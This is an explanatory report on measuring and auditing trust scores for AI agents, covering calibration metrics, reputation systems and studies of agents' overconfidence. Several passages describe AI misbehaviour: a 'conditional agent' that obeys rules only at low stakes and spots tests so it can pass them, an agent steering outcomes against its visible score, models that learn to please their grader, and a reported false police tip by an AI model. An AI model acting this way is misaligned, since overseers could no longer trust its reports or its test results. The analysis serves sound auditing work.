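The main example for PRTL\* is a game with two players. Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. If Alice gives Bob her money, he can turn the $15 into $40 and then either share it equally or keep it all. PRTL\* can express that Alice has at least 70% trust in Bob's willingness to share, and Alice can make this a condition for investing. It can also express that Alice will almost certainly come to trust Bob that much eventually, or that Bob is at least 80% sure that she already does.

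The logic follows Castelfranchi and Falcone in separating competence from willingness. Competence trust uses the best result the other party could achieve with any intention open to it. Disposition trust uses the worst result among the intentions it might actually adopt. Both are averages over the truster's beliefs about the situation.

Suppose an invoice agent gets the required approval 99% of the time if it intends to follow the policy and 60% of the time if it intends to please the supplier. The company is 90% sure that the agent would only ever intend to follow the policy, and sees a 10% chance that it might adopt either intention. Competence trust is 0.99. Disposition trust is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60, or 0.951. Disposition trust is a cautious lower limit rather than a forecast, because an agent that might try to please the supplier won't necessarily do so every time.

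In PRTL\*, the 90% and the 10% come from the truster's prior knowledge of the other party's goals and intentions. Huang and Kwiatkowska don't say how to measure these percentages for a real agent. They provide definitions and proofs but no working software or experiments.

A more basic obstacle is that the general problem is undecidable. No program can determine whether every PRTL\* statement is true of every possible system, even if the statements concern only one agent's beliefs. Monitoring a log is much easier because the log is finite and has already happened, whereas checking a PRTL\* statement requires considering every possible future and how each agent's beliefs would change in it. The monitor designed by Herd and colleagues, for example, needs time roughly proportional to the length of the log multiplied by the length of the rule.

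Huang and Kwiatkowska found three restricted versions that a program can always solve:

- One looks only a limited number of steps ahead. The time it needs can still grow exponentially with the size of the problem.
- Another has no limit on the number of steps, but it covers only one agent's beliefs and trust, and it can't express beliefs about beliefs. It is also very demanding for large systems.
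- The third runs in polynomial time, which usually makes it practical for larger systems. It can ask how likely it is that one agent will eventually trust another, but only if "trust" means complete certainty.

The fastest version therefore can't express the statement that a company trusts its invoice agent with a probability of 0.99.

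## Calibration: whether the score matches what happens

If the invoice agent scores 0.99 on each of a thousand payments, we would expect about ten of them to lack the required approval. If auditors find fifty, the score is badly calibrated, even though the method behind it may have looked sound.

A calibrated score may still be poor at discrimination, the ability to separate payments that go well from those that don't. A score can also discriminate well without being calibrated, so a company needs to measure both.

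### Three measures on a hundred payments

Suppose auditors check 100 payments, each of which had received one of three scores:

| Score | Payments | With approval | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 45 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 24 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the score and the observed rate, weighted by the number of payments in each group:

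ECE = 0.50 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.045

Most scores take many more values, so people first sort them into ranges, such as 0.8 to 0.9. The result depends somewhat on the ranges they choose.

The Brier score is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a payment with approval and 0 for a violation. Lower is better. At a score of 0.95, a payment with approval adds 0.0025 to the total, while a violation adds 0.9025. The average over the hundred payments is 0.146. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get the best expected result by reporting the probability they believe.

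Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, start from a classic result that splits the Brier score into two parts:

Brier score = calibration + refinement

The calibration part is the average squared gap between the score and the observed rate, which is 0.003 here. The refinement part is the average of rate × (1 − rate) over the groups, which is 0.143. Correcting the three scores would remove only the calibration part, so it would improve this scorer very little. To do much better, the scorer would have to sort the payments into groups that are closer to all good or all bad, which would lower the refinement part.

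A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen payment with approval has a higher score than a randomly chosen violation, with ties counting as half. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The next table compares the original scores with two alternatives for the same hundred payments:

| Scores | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
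|---|---|---|---|
| The original three | 0.045 | 0.72 | 0.146 |
| 0.79 for every payment | 0 | 0.50 | 0.166 |
| Half of each original score | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.289 |

The constant score has perfect calibration and no discrimination. Halving the scores makes them poorly calibrated but doesn't change their discrimination, because it still ranks the payments in the same order.

An ECE of 0.045 isn't good evidence that the original scores are wrong. Even if all three were exactly right, chance alone would produce an average ECE of about 0.05 in a sample of this size, because gaps in either direction add to the total.

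Calibration matters most to people who act on the score. Suppose the company has a person check any payment with more than an 8% chance of lacking approval. It won't check the payments scored 0.95, because that score implies a 5% chance, although 10% of them lacked approval. Foster and Hart prove that the calibration error, measured in the losses from such a decision, equals the decision-maker's regret. Here, the regret is how much the company would have saved by treating each 0.95 as 0.90 and each 0.60 as 0.50.

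### When almost every run goes well

Suppose a company has ten agents that make equal numbers of payments. Nine never break the approval rule, and the tenth breaks it 10% of the time, so 1% of all payments are violations. If a scorer gives every agent 0.99, the ECE is 0 and the Brier score is:

0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.0099

The constant score doesn't tell the agents apart at all, even though its Brier score of 0.0099 looks excellent. Scoring each agent by its true success rate would give 0.90 to the tenth agent and 1 to the others. This would raise the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.95 but lower the Brier score by only 9%, to 0.0090. When failures are rare, a Brier score means little unless readers also know the Brier score of a constant prediction.

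### Wrong priors and too few failures

A Bayesian score can be miscalibrated because its prior is wrong. *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, from the statistics program Stan, explains that 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time if the true values come from the prior. Suppose a company starts its new agents at Beta(99,1), a score of 0.99 with the weight of 100 runs, but these agents violate the rule on 5% of payments, so the correct score is 0.95. An agent's score is still 0.97 after 100 payments with five violations, and 0.954 after 1,000 payments with fifty. This error shrinks with more evidence, unlike the error from a penalty that counts each failure several times.

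Rare failures make such errors hard to find. If an agent violates the rule 1% of the time, the standard error of the rate measured over 400 runs is:

√(0.01 × 0.99 / 400) = 0.005

The standard error is half a percentage point, which is half the violation rate. The auditors should expect about four violations, but an agent that deserved a score of 0.98 would have four or fewer about one time in ten, and an agent that deserved 0.995 would have four or more about one time in seven. The auditors would need 9,900 runs to reduce the standard error to a tenth of a percentage point.

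### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose the company lets the agent pay alone when the score is at least 0.90, and a clerk handles the other payments. The company will learn how often the agent's payments go well at a score of 0.95, but not how often they would go well at 0.60. If the agent would have handled almost all the payments at 0.60 correctly, the company won't find out, and the clerk will keep doing unnecessary work.

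The distortion is worse when the selection uses information that the scorer lacks, for example when a reviewer stops bad payments before they go out. Suppose 1,000 proposed payments each score 0.90, and 100 of them lack approval. If the reviewer stops 80 of those 100, about 98% of the remaining 920 have approval, so the score looks too low even though it exactly matched the approval rate among all the proposed payments.

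The company can correct for selection by checking a random sample of the payments it held back. If it holds back 200 payments and auditors check 10 of them at random, each checked payment stands for 20. The auditors can compare each proposed payment with the approval records without sending any money. The correction works only if the auditors choose at random instead of picking suspicious cases.

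Late labels cause a similar error. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, October 2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". As with the $45,000 payment, a score that counted runs as successes when no one had reported a problem would have counted this one as a success throughout August.

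Suppose the invoice agent makes 100 payments a month, 2% of them are violations, and each violation takes two months to surface. After six months there have been 12 violations, but the company knows about only 8. A score based on the whole record is slightly too high. A score based on the last 200 payments is always close to 1, because each violation surfaces just as its payment drops out of the record. Forgetting old outcomes helps a scorer follow a changing agent, but it also inflates the score more when violations surface late.

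The company could wait two months before counting any payment as good, but it would be slow to notice real changes. Waiting also doesn't help with violations that nobody ever finds.

### Errors that cancel out

A score can match the average outcome over a period even if it is wrong throughout that period. Suppose a score stays at 0.95 for a year. Every payment has approval until the end of June. In July the operator installs a new model, and from then on 10% of payments lack approval. If the agent makes the same number of payments in each half, 95% of the year's payments have approval, so the score appears perfectly calibrated even though it was too low before the update and too high after it.

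The same thing can happen across contexts. Suppose 90% of payments go to domestic suppliers, and 99% of those payments have approval, compared with only 59% of payments to foreign suppliers. A score of 0.95 for every payment is again calibrated overall, but a manager who relies on it for foreign invoices will see about eight times as many unapproved payments as she expects.

Auditors can find both problems by measuring calibration separately for each period and each kind of supplier. But as with the reference class problem, narrower groups contain fewer payments, which makes the gaps harder to distinguish from chance.

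### What a coherent forecaster expects

Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that coherent forecasters, meaning those whose degrees of belief obey the rules of probability, expect to be well calibrated.

In his setting, a forecaster gives a probability before each event and learns the outcome before making the next forecast. She may test herself on any set of events, provided she decides whether to include each one using only what she knows beforehand. For example, she could take all payments that she scored between 0.89 and 0.91, or all payments that came right after a violation. Dawid's theorem is that if the test set keeps growing, then with probability 1:

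share of events that happen − average forecast → 0

The proof treats each forecast as the price of a fair bet. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, the expected difference between outcome and forecast is zero, whatever has happened before, so the average difference shrinks towards zero as forecasts accumulate.

Auditors should choose the test payments without regard to whether they were approved. If they include only payments they already know lacked approval, the share of good payments is zero whatever the scores were. A company that audits only payments someone has complained about comes close to this.

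The "probability 1" in the theorem is the forecaster's own, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the forecasts will match what happens. In a comment printed with the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane gives the example of someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on even-numbered ones. This person is coherent and expects to be perfectly calibrated. Oakes (1985) showed that for any coherent forecaster there is a possible world in which the forecasts are miscalibrated. For example, the true chance of the event might be 0.6 whenever the forecaster announces 0.9.

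Dawid's example of a wrong model uses the score from the section on counting, (r + 1) / (r + s + 2). Suppose the invoice agent's violations come in clusters. After a payment with approval, the chance of a violation is 1%, but after a violation it is 50%. In the long run about 2% of payments are violations, so the score settles at 0.98 and 98% of payments have approval. Auditors who compare only these two figures will find nothing wrong. But if they look only at payments that came right after a violation, they will find that only half have approval.

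The theorem also implies that a coherent forecaster gives zero probability to being miscalibrated in the long run, so no record of failures can convince her that she is. If she corrects her forecasts anyway, she is no longer coherent. Dawid thought this counted against the theory of coherence. He recommended that forecasters treat their own probabilities like the output of a statistical program, which people use while it works and change when it clearly doesn't. A trust score is usually the output of a program, so a company can correct it without contradicting itself.

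When outcomes arrive late, even a coherent forecaster may not expect her own scores to be calibrated. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) conclude that she always expects calibration if she knows all the earlier outcomes. Without that feedback, she expects it on a set of exchangeable events only if she also considers them independent. For example, suppose the auditors in the first section score 100 payments at 0.92 before checking any. They expect to find approval on about 98 if the agent follows the current rule, or about 40 if it follows the old one, so they don't expect a count near 92.

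### Calibration on any sequence

Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of events, without knowing anything about what produces them, but must choose some forecasts at random.

*Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) explains why randomness is necessary. If someone sees each forecast and makes the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 50%, every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. An invoice agent that could see its score could do this by getting approval only when the score was below 0.5. It could not do this if the scorer picked, say, 0.3 or 0.6 at random and the agent had to act before knowing which.

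*Calibration*, a later survey by Foster and Vohra (2011), proves a version of the theorem by treating forecasting as a game against Nature. Nature chooses the outcomes, possibly at random, and the forecaster loses more the worse her calibration is. If she knew Nature's method, she could calculate the chance of each event, round it to the nearest value on a fixed list, and be nearly calibrated. So she has a good reply to every method Nature could use. By the minimax theorem, a basic result about such games, she must also have one randomized method that works against all of them.

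A perfectly calibrated score can still be of little use to the people who rely on it. Suppose an agent gets approval for every second payment. In the survey's small examples, a constant forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on such a sequence. Forecasts that alternate correctly between 0.1 and 0.9 are not perfectly calibrated, but they are far more useful, with a Brier score of 0.01 compared with 0.25 for the constant forecast.

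Stricter tests don't fully solve the problem. Auditors could check calibration separately after each pattern of recent outcomes, but Foster and Vohra describe forecasting methods that would eventually pass any list of such checks. They also discuss a theorem by the economist Alvaro Sandroni, which covers any test that ends after a fixed number of forecasts and rarely fails someone who knows the true probabilities. The theorem shows that someone who knows nothing can pass such a test with high probability by using the right random method.

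These methods also converge slowly. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, prove that the error generally shrinks no faster than 1/√T after T forecasts, so halving it takes at least four times as many forecasts. A manager would also struggle to use a score that could randomly be 0.3 or 0.6 for the same payment.

Calibration tests are still worth running, because most scorers don't use methods designed to pass them and ordinary scores often fail. But passing shows only that the scores match the observed frequencies, so the company should also check whether the score separates good payments from bad ones better than a constant score does.

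### How well agents predict their own success

The largest study of agents' calibration so far is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid 2026. The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web research and working with files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The agents attempted each task five times. After finishing, each agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100.

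The study therefore tests only the confidence that agents state themselves. A score that someone else computed from their records could be better or worse. Rabanser and colleagues chose stated confidence because most people who use these models through ordinary interfaces have no other measure.

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it has barely changed, and in some of the newest models it got worse. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists results for all 15 agents. The table shows three of them, next to the Brier score that each would have earned by always stating its own overall success rate:

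| Agent | Success rate | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best calibrated | 74.6% | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Most successful | 80.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Least successful | 16.7% | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.14 |

The confidence scores of the agent that succeeds most often barely distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Only three of the 15 agents have scores that predict success better than a constant forecast equal to the agent's overall success rate. This comparison slightly favors the constant forecast, since nobody knows the exact success rate in advance, but for most of the agents the gap is large.

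Calibration also depends on the task. The agents were better calibrated on GAIA than on τ-bench, where all of them were severely overconfident. On τ-bench, accepting only an agent's most confident answers barely raised the success rate for most models. A company therefore can't assume that an agent will be as well calibrated on invoices as it was on a benchmark.

Wrong answer keys can cause part of the overconfidence, because an agent that correctly solves a task with a wrong key is marked as failing. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26, and calibration improved on these verified tasks. Mistakes by auditors would distort a trust score's calibration in the same way.

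*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found even larger gaps on 100 difficult programming tasks. After one agent finished a task, another agent running on the same model reviewed the work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
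| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

Estimates made before work began separated successes from failures slightly better for all three models, perhaps because seeing a plausible solution raises a model's confidence. With only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence, and for GPT-5.2-Codex the ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30. But that reviewer lowered its estimates about equally for correct and incorrect work, so it got no better at finding failures.

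Every method in the study had a worse Brier score than a constant prediction equal to the model's success rate. The models tested are about a year old, so current ones may do better.

A separate model may estimate an agent's chance of success better than the agent itself does. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), from Salesforce AI Research, estimates the chance that a run succeeded by feeding features of the whole run into a simple statistical model. This method beat strong existing methods on both calibration and discrimination across eight benchmarks. Its output is closer to a trust score because it is based on the record of the run rather than the agent's own estimate.

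### The missing test of a deployed score

No published study seems to compare the trust scores of agents in real use with what those agents did next. The closest is *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (Sharma, Sharma and Sharma, 2026). TrustBench scores an agent's action just before it is carried out and can then allow it, ask for confirmation or block it.

TrustBench's score combines the agent's stated confidence, adjusted using past data, with checks such as whether the agent's sources exist and are up to date. The confidence has a weight of 0.3 and the checks 0.7. Sharma and colleagues report that the system reduced harmful actions by 87%. This figure is the share TrustBench caught from a set of actions they already knew to be harmful. They describe the system's effect on ordinary tasks only in general terms.

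TrustBench doesn't report how often actions with a given score turned out well. It adjusts the confidence to match ratings from a small language model acting as a judge, so the adjusted confidence can at best predict those ratings. The total score is a weighted sum, like the composite scores described earlier, so it couldn't be read as the chance that an action is safe even if the confidence were well calibrated. The rate of harm rose by 25% to 35% when checks designed for one field were applied to another, such as medical checks to financial tasks.

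Designers also sometimes set the conversion into a probability by hand. In Ding and colleagues' study of trust in a chatbot, the formula for people's ratings only produces values from 0.3 to 0.7. Someone who gives the chatbot full marks for reliability and predictability therefore counts as having 70% trust in it, before the system adds evidence from their behaviour.

### Correcting a score

The simplest repair is to recalibrate the score on held-out runs, which were not used to build it. The auditors compare scores with outcomes on these runs and replace each score with the observed rate. In the table of 100 payments, 0.95 would become 0.90 and 0.60 would become 0.50. They need to test the new scores on other payments, because the new scores were set to match these 100. The new 0.50 comes from 20 payments and has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

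Two common methods use the data more economically. Platt scaling adjusts all the scores with one formula that has only two numbers to estimate:

new log odds = a + b × old log odds

For example, it could halve all the odds. That would turn 0.95 into 0.90, which fits the table, but it would also turn 0.80 into 0.67, which doesn't. Isotonic regression, which TrustBench uses, is more flexible. It allows any correction that never reverses the order of two scores, but it needs more data.

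Neither method can do much to help the scores distinguish good work from bad, because both keep the scores in the same order. Kaddour and colleagues found that Platt scaling lowered the ECE of the GPT-5.2-Codex reviewer from 0.42 to 0.01, though they don't say whether they fitted it on different tasks from those used to measure the ECE. The corrected estimates would still have an AUROC of only 0.58 for separating good work from bad.

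Recalibration on held-out runs assumes that future runs will resemble the held-out ones and that the recorded outcomes are correct. An update to the agent can suddenly make the first assumption false.

Online recalibration keeps adjusting the score as outcomes arrive. Foster and Hart analyse a simple version. Whenever the original scorer gives 0.95, the company publishes the share of earlier payments scored 0.95 that had approval. If 45 of the first 50 did, it publishes 0.90. Foster and Hart call this "calibeating" because, in the long run, the Brier score of the published scores is at least as good as the refinement part of the original scorer's Brier score, so the company keeps the original scorer's skill at sorting payments and removes its calibration error.

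This holds for any sequence of outcomes, so the company doesn't have to assume the agent stays the same. But the comparison is with the best single correction for each score, and no single correction works well for an agent that changes halfway through the year. If all payments scored 0.95 have approval until July and only 90% do afterwards, the running average falls slowly and ends the year at 95%. The method also needs each payment's outcome before the next payment, which late audits don't provide.

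Foster and Hart prove that the running average works for every proper scoring rule that changes smoothly with the forecast, but not for all the others. Their guarantee therefore doesn't cover companies that use a threshold such as "pay alone above 0.95", because the loss jumps at the threshold.

Conformal methods leave the score unchanged and use past cases to choose a threshold with a known error rate. Suppose the company wants to flag at least 90% of violations. It collects 99 past violations, sorts them by score and flags every future payment that scores no higher than the 90th lowest. If the next violation is exchangeable with the earlier ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being flagged.

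This works even if the scores aren't calibrated. But if they don't separate violations from proper payments well, the threshold will be so high that the company also flags most of its proper payments. At a violation rate of 1%, it would take about 9,900 payments to collect 99 violations. A 90% guarantee is possible with as few as nine violations, if the company uses the highest of their scores as the threshold.

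The 90% is also an average. With one particular set of 99 violations, the true share could easily be 85% or 95%, and it could be much lower for foreign suppliers than for domestic ones. Some versions move the threshold after each miss, which keeps the long-run share on target even when the agent changes, but they also require someone to discover the misses.

### Checking a score without the outcomes

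*Trust Dynamics* (Lenart, Bielecki and colleagues, 2019) tested a trust score on a year of logs from sixty axle counters, devices that report when a train enters or leaves a stretch of railway track. The logs held 1,142,302 entries, and there was no list of the errors. Lenart and colleagues therefore replaced some messages at random, treated the original log as correct, and checked whether the score fell at the altered entries. They tried errors spread evenly over time and errors in short bursts.

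The score uses the order of messages, reports from neighbouring counters and each device's recent errors. In the sample log, one "occupied" message has a trust of 0.9. A second, less than a minute later with no "clear" in between, has a trust of only 0.3.

The company could test its invoice scorer in the same way, by deleting approvals from copies of old logs and checking whether the score drops. This test wouldn't show whether a score of 0.9 means 90%, because the testers decide how many approvals to delete. Real violations may also look different from deleted approvals, and the original logs may contain violations that nobody has found.

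Programmers can test the arithmetic by simulation. They draw a success rate from the prior, simulate a record of payments and check whether the 90% interval contains that rate. As Stan's explanation implies, it should do so in 90% of simulations. If the share is different, the program has a mistake. Even if the program passes, the prior could still be wrong about real agents.

Auditors can also compare a score with its own later values. Suppose a group of payments has an average score of 0.95 when the invoices arrive and 0.90 just before the money goes out. If both scores were calibrated, both averages would match the share of these payments that have approval, so at least one average must be wrong. This check needs no audits, but it can't detect an error that is the same in both scores.

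A small random audit is usually more informative than any of these substitutes. With 100 randomly chosen payments, the standard error at a score of 0.95 is about 2 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a true rate of 0.85, but not to tell 0.95 from 0.96.

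## Agents and reporters with reasons to distort the record

A random audit shows how an agent behaves on payments like those in the sample. If the agent would behave differently with more money at stake, an audit of small payments won't reveal it, no matter how many the auditors check.

### Ten thousand clean payments

Suppose the invoice agent has made 10,000 payments under $5,000 without a violation, and the company is about to let it pay bills of up to $1 million. The auditors think the agent is probably reliable whatever the amount, but they see a 5% chance that it is a conditional agent, one that follows the rules only when little is at stake.

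On small payments, a conditional agent behaves exactly like a reliable one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, as with the two approval thresholds in the first section, and after 10,000 clean small payments the probability that the agent is conditional is still 5%. A beta score that started from the uniform prior would be 10,001/10,002, or 0.9999.

That score forecasts the next small payment well but not the next large one, because small and large payments aren't exchangeable. If a conditional agent would skip the approval on half of its large payments, and a reliable agent on 1 in 1,000, the score for the next large payment should be 0.95 × 0.999 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.974. The risk of a violation is then about 260 times what the beta score implies.

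The argument depends on the agent being able to tell small payments from large ones, which is easy when the amount is on the invoice. It also depends on a conditional agent being exactly as careful as a reliable one on small payments, and this assumption is less secure. If a reliable agent broke the rule on 1 small payment in 10,000 and a conditional agent on 5, then 10,000 clean payments would lower the probability that the agent is conditional from 5% to 0.1%.

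The 5% has to come from something other than the record. An auditor who started at one in a million would also stay there. The record is equally consistent with an agent that will misbehave only on the next 29 February, so the auditors need some other reason to take one suspicion more seriously than another.

Cheating usually pays better on a large deal, so sellers in online markets have an incentive to wait for one. Gaur, Sharma and Bedi (2013), in *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce*, call this the value-imbalance problem, in which a seller is honest in small sales to build a reputation and then cheats in a big one.

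Their remedy, like Jøsang and Ismail's, is to let valuable sales change the score more. In their example, a sale worth 100 moves a score of 0.45 by 0.24, and a sale worth 2,500 moves it by 0.42, which is less than twice the effect for 25 times the value. Steeper weights would lower the cheat's score further, but only after the first large loss.

### Evidence that could lower the suspicion

Clean payments at comparable stakes are the most direct evidence. With the rates above, each clean large payment roughly halves the odds that the agent is conditional, and five in a row bring the probability below 0.2%. But the company has to risk large sums to get this evidence, and it learns little about an agent that would wait for a $10 million payment.

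The company could instead test the agent with realistic invoices that move no real money. This works only if the agent can't foresee which invoices are tests. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a conditional agent would recognise every test of this kind and behave well on it. If it recognises none, it skips the approval on half of them. The likelihood ratio for ten clean tests is then:

0.80 + 0.20 × 0.5^10 ≈ 0.80

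The suspicion falls from 5% to 4%, and another thousand tests of the same kind would leave it there. If the agent instead had a separate 80% chance of recognising each test, ten clean tests would lower the suspicion to 1.8%, and further tests would keep lowering it. A company therefore learns more from varied tests than from repeating one test many times.

Evidence about an agent's internal workings could help even if its behaviour never differs. Suppose a program that reads a model's internal activity raises an alert for 60% of conditional agents and 5% of reliable ones. An alert would raise the probability that an agent is conditional from 5% to 39%, and no alert would lower it to 2.2%. But nobody has a collection of naturally occurring conditional agents on which to measure the 60% rate. Researchers can train some on purpose, but these may differ from agents that become conditional by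 accident.

### Why reputations fade

In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, the economists Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) study a long-lived player that might be committed to behaving well or might be strategic, meaning that it behaves well only when this serves its interests. The other players see only noisy signals of its actions. Under fairly general conditions, if the player is strategic, the others eventually become almost certain that it is. This holds in every equilibrium, a situation in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

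To see why, suppose auditors flag 1% of payments when an agent is careful and 3% when it cuts corners. If the company is 99% sure that the agent is committed, one flag lowers this only to 97%, so cutting corners does little harm to the agent's reputation. If the company expected a strategic agent to imitate a committed one perfectly, it would attribute every flag to bad luck, and cutting corners wouldn't harm the agent's reputation at all. A strategic agent would then cut corners, so perfect imitation can't last, and the extra flags gradually lower the company's trust. If the agent always cut corners, the company would go from 95% sure of its commitment to 5% sure after roughly 450 payments.

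"Eventually" can be a long time, and a strategic player can profit from its reputation until then. The theorem also requires the player to be tempted repeatedly while it is being observed. The conditional agent has no such temptation with its small payments, so it accumulates no extra flags.

Cripps and colleagues conclude that a reputation can last only if something keeps renewing uncertainty about the player's type. Model updates may do this for AI agents, since each new version gives the company new reason to be unsure what type of agent it has.

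### The price of a new name

A low score deters bad behaviour only if the offender has to keep it. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) study a large population whose members meet in random pairs and can change their names for free. Anyone treated worse than a newcomer would return under a new name, so the population can't punish offenders more harshly than it treats newcomers.

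Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment until they have built a record. Friedman and Resnick prove that, when players sometimes make mistakes, no equilibrium sustains much more cooperation than this arrangement. Honest newcomers suffer under it because other players can't distinguish them from returning cheats.

This changes the starting score for a new agent. Suppose genuinely new invoice agents violate the rule on 1% of payments, but one "new" agent in ten is an old offender under a new name that violates it on 30%. A newcomer should then start at 0.96 instead of 0.99.

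Friedman and Resnick discuss two ways to discourage people from changing names. One is to charge an entry fee, as Gaur and colleagues note eBay does for sellers, but a fee also keeps out honest people who expect to earn little. The other is to issue free names that can't be replaced. A trusted body gives each person one name per market, using encryption so that it can't tell which name belongs to whom. For software agents, it would make sense to tie the name to the operator, because an operator can start a hundred agents almost for free.

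Reputation can also work like a deposit. In Trunits, one of the systems that Gaur and colleagues compare, a seller must put enough reputation units into escrow to cover each sale, and loses them if the buyer is dissatisfied. The reputation earned from a few small sales therefore can't cover one very large sale. According to Gaur and colleagues, Trunits doesn't solve the problems of sellers who cheat once and leave or sellers who run several accounts at once.

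### One operator with many names

Multiple identities are a bigger threat when agents vouch for each other. *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) treats reputation as a calculation on a network of who vouches for whom. A Sybil is a fake identity created to influence the result.

No symmetric reputation function can resist Sybils. A function is symmetric if it uses only the pattern of links and gives no member a special role. In the proof, an attacker creates a fake copy of the entire network. Every real member then has a double with the same pattern of links and therefore the same score, so one of the attacker's doubles shares the top score.

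Functions that measure trust outward from a particular member can do better. One is maximum flow, which treats each link as a pipe with limited capacity. Suppose the invoice company trusts an audit firm with a weight of 20, and the firm vouches for an agent with a weight of 15. At most 15 units can flow from the company to the agent, so the agent's score is 15. If the agent's operator adds a hundred fake customers who praise the agent, the score stays at 15, because no pipe leads from the company to the fake customers except through the agent.

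The drawback is that there is no longer one public score. Two companies can get different scores for the same agent, and an excellent agent gets zero from a company if none of that company's contacts know it. The audit firm also becomes a weak point, since the company relies on its judgement.

### Discounting witnesses

Reports from other users are valuable when a company has little experience with an agent. But the agent's vendor may want good ratings, and a competitor may want bad ones.

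*Filtering Out Unfair Ratings in Bayesian Reputation Systems* (Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska, 2004) adds a filter to the beta reputation system. The scorer combines everyone's ratings into one score and also builds a separate beta distribution from each witness's ratings. If the combined score falls in, for example, the top or bottom 1% of a witness's distribution, the scorer drops that witness. It then recalculates the combined score and repeats the check until no more witnesses are dropped.

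Suppose an agent gets the required approval on only half of its payments, and ten witnesses each report on 20 payments. The honest witnesses report 10 good and 10 bad, while the dishonest ones report 20 good.

| Honest witnesses | Dishonest witnesses | Score before filtering | Score after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.75 | none, because every witness drops out |
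| 3 | 7 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

The filter gives the right answer with two dishonest witnesses, but with seven it removes the honest ones and makes the score worse than it would be without a filter. It selects witnesses by how well they agree with the group, so it fails when a majority colludes. In simulations of a marketplace, Whitby and colleagues found that the filter worked best when only a moderate share of the ratings were unfair.

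TRAVOS (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) instead checks each witness's reports against the scorer's own later experience. As Nunes and colleagues describe it, the scorer starts with a beta score from its own dealings and calculates its confidence in that score, which is the share of the distribution that lies close to the mean. For 18 good runs and 2 bad ones, 86% of the distribution lies within 0.1 of the mean. The scorer asks witnesses only if its confidence is below a chosen threshold.

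Before using a witness's report, TRAVOS looks up what happened after similar reports from the same witness. Suppose a supplier reports 95 good payments and 5 bad ones, which gives a score of about 0.94, and TRAVOS groups this report with the supplier's other reports between 0.8 and 1. If 19 of the 20 dealings that followed such reports went well, there is a 94% probability that the true success rate after them is in that range. TRAVOS then moves the report slightly towards the uniform distribution, so the 100 payments count as about 49.

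If only 6 of 12 dealings had gone well, the probability would be 0.7%, and the same 100 payments would count as less than a tenth of one payment.

In TRAVOS, colluding witnesses can't outvote the scorer's own experience. In simulations by Teacy and colleagues, witnesses' reports still helped when half the witnesses were deliberately misleading. But the scorer needs a history with each witness, and Nunes and colleagues point out that TRAVOS can record outcomes only as success or failure. *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (Yu, 2016) describes software that learns by trial and error which witnesses to ask and how much to favor its own experience over their reports. Yu reports that this method is robust against collusion.

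All methods that rely on a witness's track record face the two-type problem again. A vendor could report honestly on a hundred minor agents and lie about the one that earns it the most money. Its honest reports would be equally likely whether or not it planned to lie.

### Models that learn to please their grader

A language model has no reputation to protect in the way a seller does, so the 5% needs another source, possibly training. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores what a model does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do what its developers want or whatever the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second tendency reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

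The two tendencies produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so more training examples of that kind can't distinguish them. More small payments can't expose a conditional agent for the same reason.

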